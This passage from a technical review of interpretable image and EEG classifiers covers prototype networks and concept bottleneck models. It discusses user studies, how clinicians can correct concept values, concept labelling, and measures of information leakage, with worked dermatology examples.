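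They demonstrated both with ProtoPNets trained on birds. First, they took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head, and altered some of the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity.

Nobody is likely to tamper with a hospital's images in this way, so the second experiment matters more. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. When they showed the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed ones. A user who saw one bird's head matched to another would have assumed that the match was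 based on the head's shape or colour, when part of the score came from the compression. A hospital that sends its sickest patients to one scanner could create the same problem. Training on deliberately altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

ProtoPNet's display can add to the confusion. According to *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), the software marks a match by enlarging the coarse grid of similarities to the size of the image and drawing a rectangle around the highest values. But in most deep networks, the numbers for one cell of the grid also depend on pixels well outside that rectangle. BagNet avoids this problem by using small patches.

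*HIVE* (2021) reports tests of both designs, each with 50 lay people. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and four possible answers without the species' names, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. When the model's own answer was right, they chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, the post-hoc method. Guessing would give 25%. Participants also had to say which answer BagNet had given, which they could do just by finding the map with the most evidence. Even when BagNet was right, they managed this only about half the time, probably because the maps for the leading species looked much alike. Explanations should be easier to read when the choice is between "disease" and "no disease" than when it is among 200 bird species.

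When participants saw a single answer and its explanation, they believed 54% of ProtoPNet's wrong answers and 58% of BagNet's. They also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with those of ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and did not track ProtoPNet's either.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that these tests were unfair to prototypes. Participants had to rate a vague idea numerically, did not see the similarity scores, and looked at rectangles that could include part of the bird when the network had responded to the background. Their own tests used outlines that followed the high-similarity area. They showed people pairs of matched patches from six kinds of prototype network and asked which pairs had the same content, with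 "both" and "neither" as options. Even with this fairer display, people accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43% of those from the best network.

In another of their tests, people saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image and guessed the model's answer. For ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time. That figure may overstate the model's transparency, because each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level, and participants could have got the answer by comparing these numbers without looking at the pictures. Together, the two results show that people can follow how a prototype network adds up its matches, but the weakness is in the matches themselves, more than half of which people disagree with.

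Such tests use birds, cars and animals, which anyone can compare. Hoffmann and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in medicine, where strange matches are harder to recognise. A non-specialist using ProtoPMed-EEG might accept a poor match between two recordings because she doesn't know which features should agree. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have to infer how the model weighs features such as the height and spacing of the waves.

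### Making the matches more sensible

A team with some of the same members later asked specialists to judge EEG matches. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) covers a different task, finding the brief spikes that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. Four neurologists and a trainee specialist looked at 100 recordings with clear spikes. For each recording, they ranked four possible matches by similarity, without knowing where the matches came from.

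| Source of the match | Ranked most similar | Accuracy at detecting spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prototype network | 5.2% | 80.2% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% | – |
| Nearest neighbour in an ordinary network | 37.0% | 77.2% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN, the new model | 47.4% | 81.2% |

Specialists preferred a random recording with the same label to the match chosen by the standard prototype network, even though that network was almost as accurate as the new one. A team building any prototype network could run the same test before showing the matches to users. Including random examples makes the result easy to interpret.

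Unlike the standard network, ProtoEEG-kNN uses a similarity score that combines the network's own comparison with three measurements from each electrode channel: the signal's range, variance and mix of frequencies. The score gives more weight to channels that look likely to contain a spike. After training, the software also drops the small set of prototypes and compares each new recording with all 12,411 training recordings. Its answer is the average label of the ten most similar.

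Having more examples to choose from may account for much of the improvement. The nearest-neighbour method in the table also searches the whole training set but does not use the added measurements, and specialists ranked its matches first far more often than the standard network's. Tang and colleagues found that removing the measurements and channel weights hardly changed accuracy. They show sample matches that look worse after the removal, but the specialists did not rank matches from those versions.

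Users can also correct the examples. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes YoursProtoP, which finds prototypes that respond to several things, such as a wing in some photographs and a beak in others. It shows the user the matching patches, and if she finds them inconsistent, she groups them and the software splits the prototype by group. The user must be able to tell that the patches differ, so a medical version would need specialists' time.

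*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, still described the gap between machine and human similarity as unresolved. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent attempt to close it. Its model learns a stock of 1,024 recurring parts from images without labels. It describes each image with at most 16 of these parts and assigns every location to exactly one part, so regions cannot overlap. A separate code records how each part looks in that image, for example which type of wheel a car has. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a classifier using these descriptions was correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the underlying opaque network.

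In a test, 120 participants saw one of the model's parts and chose which of four regions in a new image it corresponded to. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 53% for two earlier methods and 25% for guessing. They still picked the wrong region in nearly a third of cases, even though the images showed familiar subjects such as birds and cars.

With DisParQ, a user cannot add up the contributions by hand, as they could with the three-prototype table, because a small neural network combines the parts into a description of the whole image before the classifier gives an answer. To find out how much each part mattered, the software has to remove it and run the model again. Pardyl and colleagues caution that even a part that looks coherent may reflect a misleading correlation in the training data, and that anyone using the method for consequential decisions would first have to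 validate it in that setting.

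## Building a model that decides through named concepts

When a prototype network matches two images, a doctor has to work out which feature they share. A concept bottleneck model names the feature. Researchers had already tried the idea when Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed how to turn an ordinary deep network into one.

The model has two parts. An encoder, g, usually a neural network, maps the input x to one value for each concept. A predictor, f, often a weighted sum, computes the answer from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)).

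### Correcting a finding

Suppose that a skin-lesion tool uses three yes-or-no findings: a blue-whitish veil (a), irregular streaks (b) and a regular pigment network (c), which counts against melanoma. Its predictor is

log odds of melanoma = −2 + 2a + 1.5b − c.

For one photograph, the encoder estimates the probabilities of the three findings as 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The log odds are −2 + 0.4 + 1.35 − 0.1 = −0.35, a risk of 41%. The dermatologist looks at the mole and sees a veil, so she sets a to 1. The log odds become −2 + 2 + 1.35 − 0.1 = 1.25, and the risk rises to 78%. Replacing a concept's value like this is called an intervention. It needs no retraining, and the dermatologist can see that the veil's contribution rose from 0.4 to 2.

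An intervention changes a number in the model, not the patient. In Koh and colleagues' example, correcting a wrong entry for swelling can improve a prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause the disease. Like the curves of an additive model, the new prediction doesn't show the effect of a treatment.

In the standard design, correcting one finding leaves the others unchanged, even those that usually occur with it. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, reports that some newer models also update related concepts. Another design stores past corrections and reapplies them to new cases where they fit. Both save the user work, but a tool that changes entries she hasn't touched should mark them so that she can check them.

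### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, based on 10 findings that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was identifying the species in 11,788 photographs of birds, based on 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They compared three ways of training the model.

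In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, and the predictor separately learns to get from those labels to the answer. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's estimates, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where the designer chooses λ. A small λ lets the encoder change what a concept's value means if that improves the answer. At zero, the labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary opaque network.

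| Training | What the predictor learns from | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The finished encoder's estimates | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | The encoder's estimates as they develop | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Opaque network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on the bird task, where joint training closed most of the gap. The concept models were also somewhat less misled by backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and then swapped the backgrounds for the test, the opaque network got 63% of the birds wrong and the concept models 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training.

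The accuracy ranking changes once somebody corrects the concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the encoder's estimates with the labels in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten knee findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model was the most accurate, because its predictor had learned from the labels. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the correct findings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint training can also cause leakage, where extra information gets into the concept values.

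If users will correct the findings, independent training is therefore the natural starting point. It also lets the encoder and predictor learn from different data. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a tool that tells two species of sparrow apart. They trained its encoder on 28,470 concept labels and its predictor on only 51 sparrows. A hospital with few confirmed cases of a disease could similarly train the encoder on images of other conditions that show the same findings.

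In the knee experiment, corrections helped less when the predictor was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. A team that prefers the weighted sum because people can read it should measure how much corrections improve it.

### Naming the concepts and labelling the cases

Knab and colleagues separate the question of which concepts a model should use from how it recognises them in the data. Earlier work often treated these as one question. Different people or programs can answer each.

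When a profession already has a checklist, its experts have named the concepts, but the list may still need pruning. For the skin-disease model in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues started with 48 terms that two dermatologists had selected, such as "plaque" and "scale". The researchers kept the 22 that occurred in at least 50 images, because an encoder can't learn to recognize a finding from a handful of examples.

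A concept can also be common but too hard to detect. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how well simple models could learn concepts and the answers those concepts were meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network probably does not recognise a room through objects it detects less reliably than the room itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. For a medical tool, this means checking the encoder's accuracy on each finding before deciding to keep that finding as a concept.

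Someone then has to label the training cases. Koh and colleagues labelled the birds by species, so if most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", they gave it to every crow. Labelling by diagnosis in the same way would be harmful in medicine, because it would record a veil on every melanoma or on none. The knee X-rays in Koh's study had separate labels for each patient. Labelling each case separately is expensive, but it can reduce the number of cases a team needs. On the knee X-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data performed as well as the opaque network trained on all of it.

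Many recent models avoid the need for people to label images by using general-purpose AI to both name the concepts and detect them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical method. A language model lists concepts that might be relevant to the task, and software filters the list. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each image fits each concept's name. The new model learns to reproduce those scores and makes its prediction from a weighted sum of only some of them.

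A high CLIP score for a concept does not mean a dermatologist would find it in the image. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) warns that labels based on such scores can be unreliable for individual images, and Barbiero and colleagues found that vision-language models could not reliably rank digits by how red they were. Corrections may not help, since *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that they can make models with automatically generated concepts less accurate. In a medical tool, it is safer to use vision-language models to suggest concept names for experts to accept or reject, and to draft labels for experts to check.

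Other methods first use software to find recurring patterns in the data, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. This can reveal features that no expert thought to list, but Knab and colleagues note that it often produces hundreds or thousands of patterns, which are hard for people to inspect. Most of the evidence on all these methods comes from pictures, which are the only data used in more than 80% of the papers in their survey.

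### When the list leaves something out

A model can be much less accurate when a concept it needs is missing. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, trained models to add two handwritten digits, using the identity of each digit as the concepts. A model with a small neural network as its predictor was right 97% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 73% when they removed the concepts for 0 and 1.

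A team can look for such gaps before training. Nápoles and colleagues calculated the accuracy limit of the seven-point checklist using only a table of labelled findings and diagnoses. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) propose judging a set of concepts in advance with a measure based on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If the accuracy limit is too low, the experts can compare cases that have the same findings but different diagnoses, and consider adding whatever distinguishes them to the list of concepts.

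The alternative is to let other information from the image reach the predictor. Koh and colleagues call this a side channel and warn that it makes corrections less clean. If the side channel also responds to the veil, deleting the veil from the list of findings removes only part of its effect on the prediction.

A side channel, which passes extra image information to the predictor, may also fail to supply a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* tested three existing designs of this kind on artificial pictures of robots, leaving out one concept that the task needed, the shape of the feet. All three could in principle have recovered it, but they failed, each for a different reason. The concept embedding model, for example, had encoded the shape of the feet but made little use of it. Adding the missing concept is therefore usually better, if experts can name it and the encoder can learn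 it.

### Concepts with a visible definition

The encoder is usually opaque, but with medical records designers can make it readable too. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, define each concept by a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A patient has "anxiety" if her record contains at least one code on the anxiety list. A psychiatrist can read the whole definition and remove a code that doesn't belong.

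Writing such lists by hand is slow, because clinicians easily think of "generalised anxiety" but may forget some of the drugs prescribed for it. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's method, the clinician supplies one code for each concept. The software calculates how much adding each remaining code would improve the predictions, and keeps the top 5%. It then proposes whichever of these the clinician seems most likely to accept, based on her earlier answers about codes that tend to appear in the same records. If she accepts, the software adds the code and refits the predictor. A clinician would probably accept the tranquilliser lorazepam for "anxiety" but reject "other insomnia", even if adding it would make the predictions more accurate.

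The researchers tested the method on 9,802 patients with depression, predicting whether a doctor would prescribe an antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. After ten proposals for each concept, the learned definitions agreed with the intended ones for 78% of patients. When the software instead used labels on individual patients, agreement was 60%. The predictions were right 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the best opaque model and 50% for guessing.

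In this test, a program took the place of a clinician and accepted every code on a list that the researchers had prepared after talking to a psychiatrist. Real clinicians would be less consistent, and they might accept codes that make a definition worse. If they accepted lorazepam for the concept "anxiety", for example, a single prescription could give that concept to a patient with epilepsy, because the drug also treats seizures. But a clinician who sees the list can notice this, which she couldn't do with an opaque detector.

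### Rules that software can check in advance

A weighted sum is easy to read but can't express every relationship. In the test with handwritten digits, it scored zero even with the full list of concepts, because the correct total depends on which two digits occur together. A neural network can learn such combinations but is opaque. Debot and colleagues propose the concept-based memory reasoner as a compromise.

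Its predictor has a rulebook that it learns during training. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. For a new case, one neural network estimates the concepts and another chooses which rule to use, strictly by giving each rule a probability. The software then applies the rule to the concepts. Suppose that the lesion tool has learned two rules:

- Refer if there is a veil and the streaks are irregular.
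- Refer if the streaks are irregular and there is no regular pigment network.

Before anyone uses the tool, software can check all eight combinations of the three findings under both rules. This would confirm that the tool never refers a lesion without irregular streaks, whichever rule it chooses. It would also show that the tool may fail to refer a lesion with a veil and irregular streaks. If the lesion also has a regular network, the tool refers it under the veil rule but not under the network rule. Debot and colleagues ran checks of this kind on a model that labels photographs of faces, and confirmed that it could never label a bald person as having wavy hair.

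Experts can also write rules themselves. When Debot and colleagues gave the digit model too small a rulebook, it learned wrong rules. After they added some correct rules partway through training, the model corrected the rest in every run. On photographs of faces and on restaurant reviews, the memory reasoner was two to four percentage points less accurate than an opaque network.

The choice of rule is still opaque. For the lesion with all three findings, the referral depends on a neural network that uses the whole photograph. Debot and colleagues prove that three suitable rules would let this network produce any answer, regardless of the concepts. For instance, it could choose "always refer" to get a yes, or "refer only if every finding is present" to get a no for a lesion that lacks one. To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the findings in the cases they apply to. The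 freedom to choose rules is also why the model's accuracy stayed at about 95% when the digits 0 and 1 were missing. Some of the information behind its answers was no longer in the concepts.

Another limit of a formal check is that it covers only the concept values inside the model, which may not match what is on the skin. A tool that refers a mole only when its encoder detects irregular streaks can still refer a harmless one if the encoder is wrong. Debot and colleagues have not yet tried their checks on a safety-critical task.

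### The inspection screen

People can take in fewer concepts than a model can use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. When shown 8 concepts, participants recognised 72% of those in an image, but when shown 32, they recognised 57%. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, but 32 is better treated as an upper limit than a target, since participants shown that many missed more than two in five. Bogani and colleagues used six. Experts who know the terms should manage more than lay people, though no result here shows how many more.

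Showing users a short list of concepts misrepresents the model if hidden concepts also affect its answer. Furby and colleagues put their 22 skin findings in a scrolling list, so users saw a few at first and could scroll to the rest. If a long list is unavoidable, designers can train the predictor to ignore most concepts or the encoder to activate only a few for each case. Knab and colleagues note that systematic comparisons of the two are limited. With the first approach, users can learn one fixed list because the predictor ignores the same concepts every time.

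The order matters because a busy doctor may check only the top entry. In the simulated corrections, Koh and colleagues checked the knee findings in a fixed order that they had worked out in advance. They checked the bird attributes in random order, and many of those checks were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes methods that choose which concepts to ask a person about. A simple version is to calculate what each possible answer would do to the result. For the mole with a predicted risk of 41%, this gives:

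| Finding | Model's estimate | Risk if absent | Risk if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.2 | 32% | 78% |
| Irregular streaks | 0.9 | 15% | 45% |
| Regular pigment network | 0.1 | 44% | 22% |

If the clinic refers patients above 50%, the veil is the only finding that could change the decision on its own, so it belongs at the top. Sorting by the model's uncertainty alone would be less useful, because an uncertain finding may have almost no weight. But if doctors know a checklist by heart, it may be better to keep its order and highlight the finding to check first.

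The controls should match the concepts. Furby and colleagues used a slider from 0 to 1 for each skin finding and counted anything above 0.5 as present. But a veil is a yes-or-no finding, so a setting of 0.6 has no clear meaning. One dermatologist might use it for a faint veil and another for a definite veil she is only fairly sure about. In the lesion tool, both would get a risk of 61%. If the designer trained the predictor independently, it learned only from findings marked present or absent, so it never learned what a faint veil implies. A slider also lets the user adjust a finding until the tool's answer matches her own.

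The 12 doctors and trainees in Furby and colleagues' study made 93 adjustments with these sliders, and 49 left the finding on the same side of 0.5. Some participants moved a slider to explore how the model would respond, so this doesn't prove that the sliders confused them. The columns of risks in the table show how the model would respond without anyone having to change an entry.

Bogani and colleagues used boxes instead, blue for a concept the model had detected and grey for one it had not. The boxes don't show how certain the model was, so a designer could add a mark to doubtful findings. The user also needs more than two states to choose from. Knab and colleagues note that a value of zero can mean weak evidence, evidence of absence or no information. If glare covers part of the mole and the dermatologist marks the veil as absent, the model's risk estimate drops to 32% for no medical reason.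 A third button, "cannot tell", could show her the range from 32% to 78% instead. For findings that doctors already grade, such as narrowing of the knee joint, the screen can offer one button for each clinical grade.

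## Checking that concepts mean what their labels say and that corrections help

A button for correcting "blue-whitish veil" is useful only if the encoder's value for that finding depends on whether a veil is present. The encoder learns to reproduce labels, and it can do so using anything that tends to accompany them in the training photographs. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept named "has stripes" that depends on the background or on some other texture. An accuracy test can miss this problem. If all the striped animals in the test photographs, and no others, stand on dry grass, a grass detector named "has stripes" will get a perfect score.

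Corrections also suffer when a concept's value doesn't mean what its label says. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) considers a bird model whose value for "curved beak" reflects the species as a whole. A user who corrects that value after looking at the beak is describing only the beak, but the predictor has learned to treat the value as evidence of the species.

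### Labels that do not match the pictures

Some concept labels are wrong before training starts. Koh and colleagues used majority voting to give every photograph of a bird species the same attribute labels. They acknowledged that these labels don't fit some photographs, because part of the bird is hidden or its appearance depends on sex or age. To measure how common these exceptions are, Saralajew and colleagues compared the species labels with the original labels, which online workers had assigned by examining each photograph. The labels matched for about 82% of the pairs of photograph and attribute, and for about 84% of the pairs where the worker was certain.

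Many disagreements involve legs, wings or tails that the photograph doesn't show. Others come from the vote, which erases differences between males and females. The workers also made mistakes, such as describing the body and tail of a bird when the photograph showed only its head.

An encoder that matched the workers' labels perfectly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The standard concept bottleneck model in the audit scored 95%. Mistakes by the workers may explain part of the gap, but a model can also reach such a score by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes, including ones that are not visible. The screen would then make it look as if the model had used the attributes to identify the species.

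Saralajew and colleagues examined where the encoder gets its evidence by building a version from BagNet, which scores small image patches separately, so that they could trace each concept to one patch. With species labels, the patch was close to the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was often using the head, which is the best clue to the species, to decide what the body looked like. Training on the workers' labels raised the figure for body concepts to 46% but lowered it for head concepts to 59%. Tails and legs stayed at 8% and 4%, so better labels only partly solved the problem. A lesion tool could similarly judge other concepts from whichever feature best indicates the diagnosis.

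Their other test works on any image model. They blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's value fell, then blurred a random area for comparison. In the patch-based model, blurring the right part lowered the value by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than blurring a random area. They also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a long list of numbers and shows the user a single probability. Blurring the right part lowered that probability by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area, yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

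### Labels from general-purpose models

One substitute for expert labels is to match images to concept names, as CLIP does. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also describes using an object detector to find the named thing and asking a vision-language model a yes-or-no question.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) compared name matching and object detection with expert labels on four collections, including one of about 10,000 images of skin lesions. It reported the AUC for each concept, which is more informative than accuracy when most labels are negative. For example, only about 20% of the bird labels are positive, so a model that marked every attribute absent would be right about 80% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

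| Source of the labels for skin lesions | Concept AUC |
|---|---|
| Experts, all training images | 0.91 |
| Experts, 340 images, ordinary training | 0.80 |
| Experts, 340 images, spread to similar images | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Match between image and concept name | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Object detector | 0.50 |

The automatic labels were almost useless here. A team that looked only at the final answers might miss such a problem. In a task of predicting gender from photographs of celebrities' faces, one model with automatic labels scored 0.99 out of 1 for its answers, while a model with full expert labels scored 0.96. But the first model's concept AUC was only 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the second.

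The method in the third row starts from a general-purpose model's numerical description of each image. It estimates a concept for a new image from labelled images with similar descriptions, and its uncertainty grows where there are few of them. The software can then prompt the expert to check the most uncertain concepts. With one of the two description models, a simple linear model trained on the skin-lesion labels did about as well, so the expert labels probably matter more than the method used to extend them to new images. The seven "concepts" in this collection are types of lesion rather than findings such as a veil, so a dermatology team would have to repeat the comparison with its own checklist. Labelling a few hundred images for this would be a modest amount of work for experts.

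### Information hidden in a concept's value

Leakage can occur even when a concept matches its label in every case. Suppose that a tool should refer a lesion if it has a veil, irregular streaks or both, and that the encoder gives these values:

| Lesion | Veil value | Streaks value | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.1 | 0 | Do not refer |
| Streaks only | 0.3 | 1 | Refer |
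| Veil only | 0.9 | 0 | Refer |
| Both findings | 0.9 | 1 | Refer |

If values above 0.5 count as present, the veil entry is always right. But the predictor can ignore the streaks and refer every lesion whose veil value exceeds 0.2. Suppose a dermatologist examines a lesion with streaks only, agrees with the tool that it has no veil, and sets the veil entry to 0. The tool then withdraws the referral, even though the streaks are still there.

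Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a rule of this form. When training put little weight on the concept labels, the first concept's values became a strong predictor of both the answer and the other concept. They propose a score for each kind of leakage. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the answer y, and let I(a, b) be the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. For a concept with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage score is

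CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

If the four kinds of lesion are equally common, knowing whether a veil is truly present removes 38% of the uncertainty about referral. The encoder's veil value removes all of it, so the score is 0.62. A score of zero means the predicted value removes no more uncertainty about the answer than the true value does.

The interconcept leakage score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

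ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √[H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)] − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √[H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)]).

In the example, true veils and true streaks are unrelated, so the second term is zero. Among lesions with no veil, the veil value separates those with streaks from those without, which gives a score of 0.41. The software averages each score over the concepts, but the separate values show which findings are risky to correct.

A model can have these problems and still score well on ordinary accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both got essentially every concept and answer right. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model stayed accurate and the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. Both leakage scores were higher for the model that failed. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost after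 full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on skin lesions, so a dermatology team should also test corrections directly.

### What to do with a bad score

Parisini and colleagues use the scores to compare models and give no cut-off for a safe score. A convenient baseline is a model with independently trained parts that rounds every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor, because its scores should be close to zero. If the team's model scores clearly higher, the next step is to train several predictors on the true concept labels, without any images, and measure their accuracy.

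| Result with the true labels | Likely cause of the leakage | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Even flexible predictors are inaccurate | The list lacks a concept that the task needs | Add the concept, or accept lower accuracy |
| Flexible predictors are accurate, a weighted sum is not | The predictor is too simple | Allow combinations of concepts |
| A weighted sum is accurate | The values can carry too much detail, or the labels count for too little in training | Round the values, or give the labels more weight |

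The first result is the most serious. When Parisini and colleagues removed 8 of 18 skin-lesion concepts, the accuracy of a flexible predictor given the true labels for the remaining concepts dropped from 99.9% to 84.0%. If a model can use intermediate concept values, training strongly favors encoding the missing information in them, and putting more weight on the labels generally did not prevent this leakage. With too much weight, the model learned the task badly in some of their tests, and leakage rose again in others.

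Rounding concept values to yes or no removes the information in their decimals but does not correct a bad label. Saralajew and colleagues tried to identify bird species from the concept values of a standard model trained on species labels. They were right 69.0% of the time with exact values and 68.5% with rounded ones, because the pattern of yes and no entries was enough to identify the species.

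Models that represent concepts by long lists of numbers need another check, because the two scores are unreliable for them. The team can train a simple model to predict the answer from the displayed values alone. For the concept embedding model with species labels, the simple model identified the species correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the full model. With the workers' labels, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. The difference roughly measures how much of the full model's accuracy a user could not explain from the displayed values.

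### Tying each concept to stored examples

These tests show a development team whether something is wrong, but a doctor using the tool still sees only a concept's name and a number. Colamonaco and colleagues propose the prototype-grounded concept model, which combines the named concepts of a bottleneck model with the stored examples of a prototype network so that the doctor can look up what the tool counts as a veil.

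The software first cuts the image into parts and blacks out everything else, so that nothing outside a part can affect its concepts. A network converts each part into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with the list for every stored example, eⱼ. Example j gets a share of the match equal to

qⱼ = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ)),

where sim measures similarity and the shares add up to 1. Each stored example has its own concept values, and the value for the new part is the average of these, weighted by the shares. The software rounds the result to yes or no before the predictor uses it, which prevents leakage through intermediate values.

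The examples and their concepts form what Colamonaco and colleagues call a concept alignment table. A lesion tool might have these three rows, shown with their shares for a mole that a surgeon has marked in ink:

| Stored image part | Share of the match | Veil | Irregular streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: milky blue film | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| B: blue surgical ink | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| C: uneven dark lines at the edge | 0.1 | No | Yes |

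The value for a veil is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the tool reports one. A dermatologist who reads the table can see that row B is wrong. If she relabels it as "no veil", the value drops to 0.2 and the tool no longer reports a veil for this mole or any later one that matches the ink. Deleting the row works less well because the remaining shares increase to make up the total. A's share becomes 0.67, and the tool still reports a veil. Relabelling is better for something that will recur, such as ink, while deletion is better for an example that resembles nothing real. She can also add an example, and the network will propose concept values for it.

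To ensure that the table reflects real images, the software replaces each learned example with part of a training image halfway through training, as ProtoPNet does. It also recomputes each example's list of numbers from that picture, so the list cannot contain anything that is not in the picture.

The table lets a dermatologist check the labels, for example by confirming that row A shows a veil, but it doesn't show how the network decides that two parts are similar. A new mole might match row A because both photographs have the same colour cast from the camera. Hoffmann and colleagues found a similar problem in prototype networks, where image compression changed the similarity scores.

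In most tests the design cost little accuracy compared with a standard concept bottleneck model:

| Task | Concepts, standard | Concepts, with stored examples | Answers, standard | Answers, with stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two coloured digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Bird species | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Traits of faces | 81.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.0% |

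The bird result provides little evidence about inspecting parts, because the software treated each photograph as a single part and worked from a network's numerical description of it. The bird model also had 350 examples and 112 concepts, which makes a table of 39,200 entries to check, while the digit model needed only 30 examples. Colamonaco and colleagues found that adding examples made the model more accurate, but they acknowledge that it also makes the table harder to review.

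To test repairs, researchers mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the digit training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. As a result, some stored examples became associated with the wrong digit. Relabelling those examples raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%.

The table also lets a user's correction to one finding update the others in the same case. If she marks the veil as absent, the software can exclude every stored example that has one and recalculate the other findings from the rest. In simulated corrections on birds and digits, this fixed more concepts per correction than a standard model did. However, one correction can also make a correct entry wrong, and on faces, where the concepts are less closely related, changing one entry at a time worked better.

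Colamonaco and colleagues did not test any of this with people. Nobody yet knows whether a dermatologist would find the ink in a table of a hundred rows, or how long it would take.

### The case for harmless leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a fault to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that practical tools often need some leakage because real lists of concepts are rarely complete.

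Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which a tool recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. If the model encodes information about spread in the value for grade, a clinician who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. They consider such a tool unsafe. Espinosa Zarlenga would let the model keep this information, provided that it does not interfere with corrections.

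This requires two conditions. Let X be the image, Y the answer, C the true concepts and R the extra information that reaches the predictor. Sufficiency means that

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

so that R holds everything the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. Localisation means that

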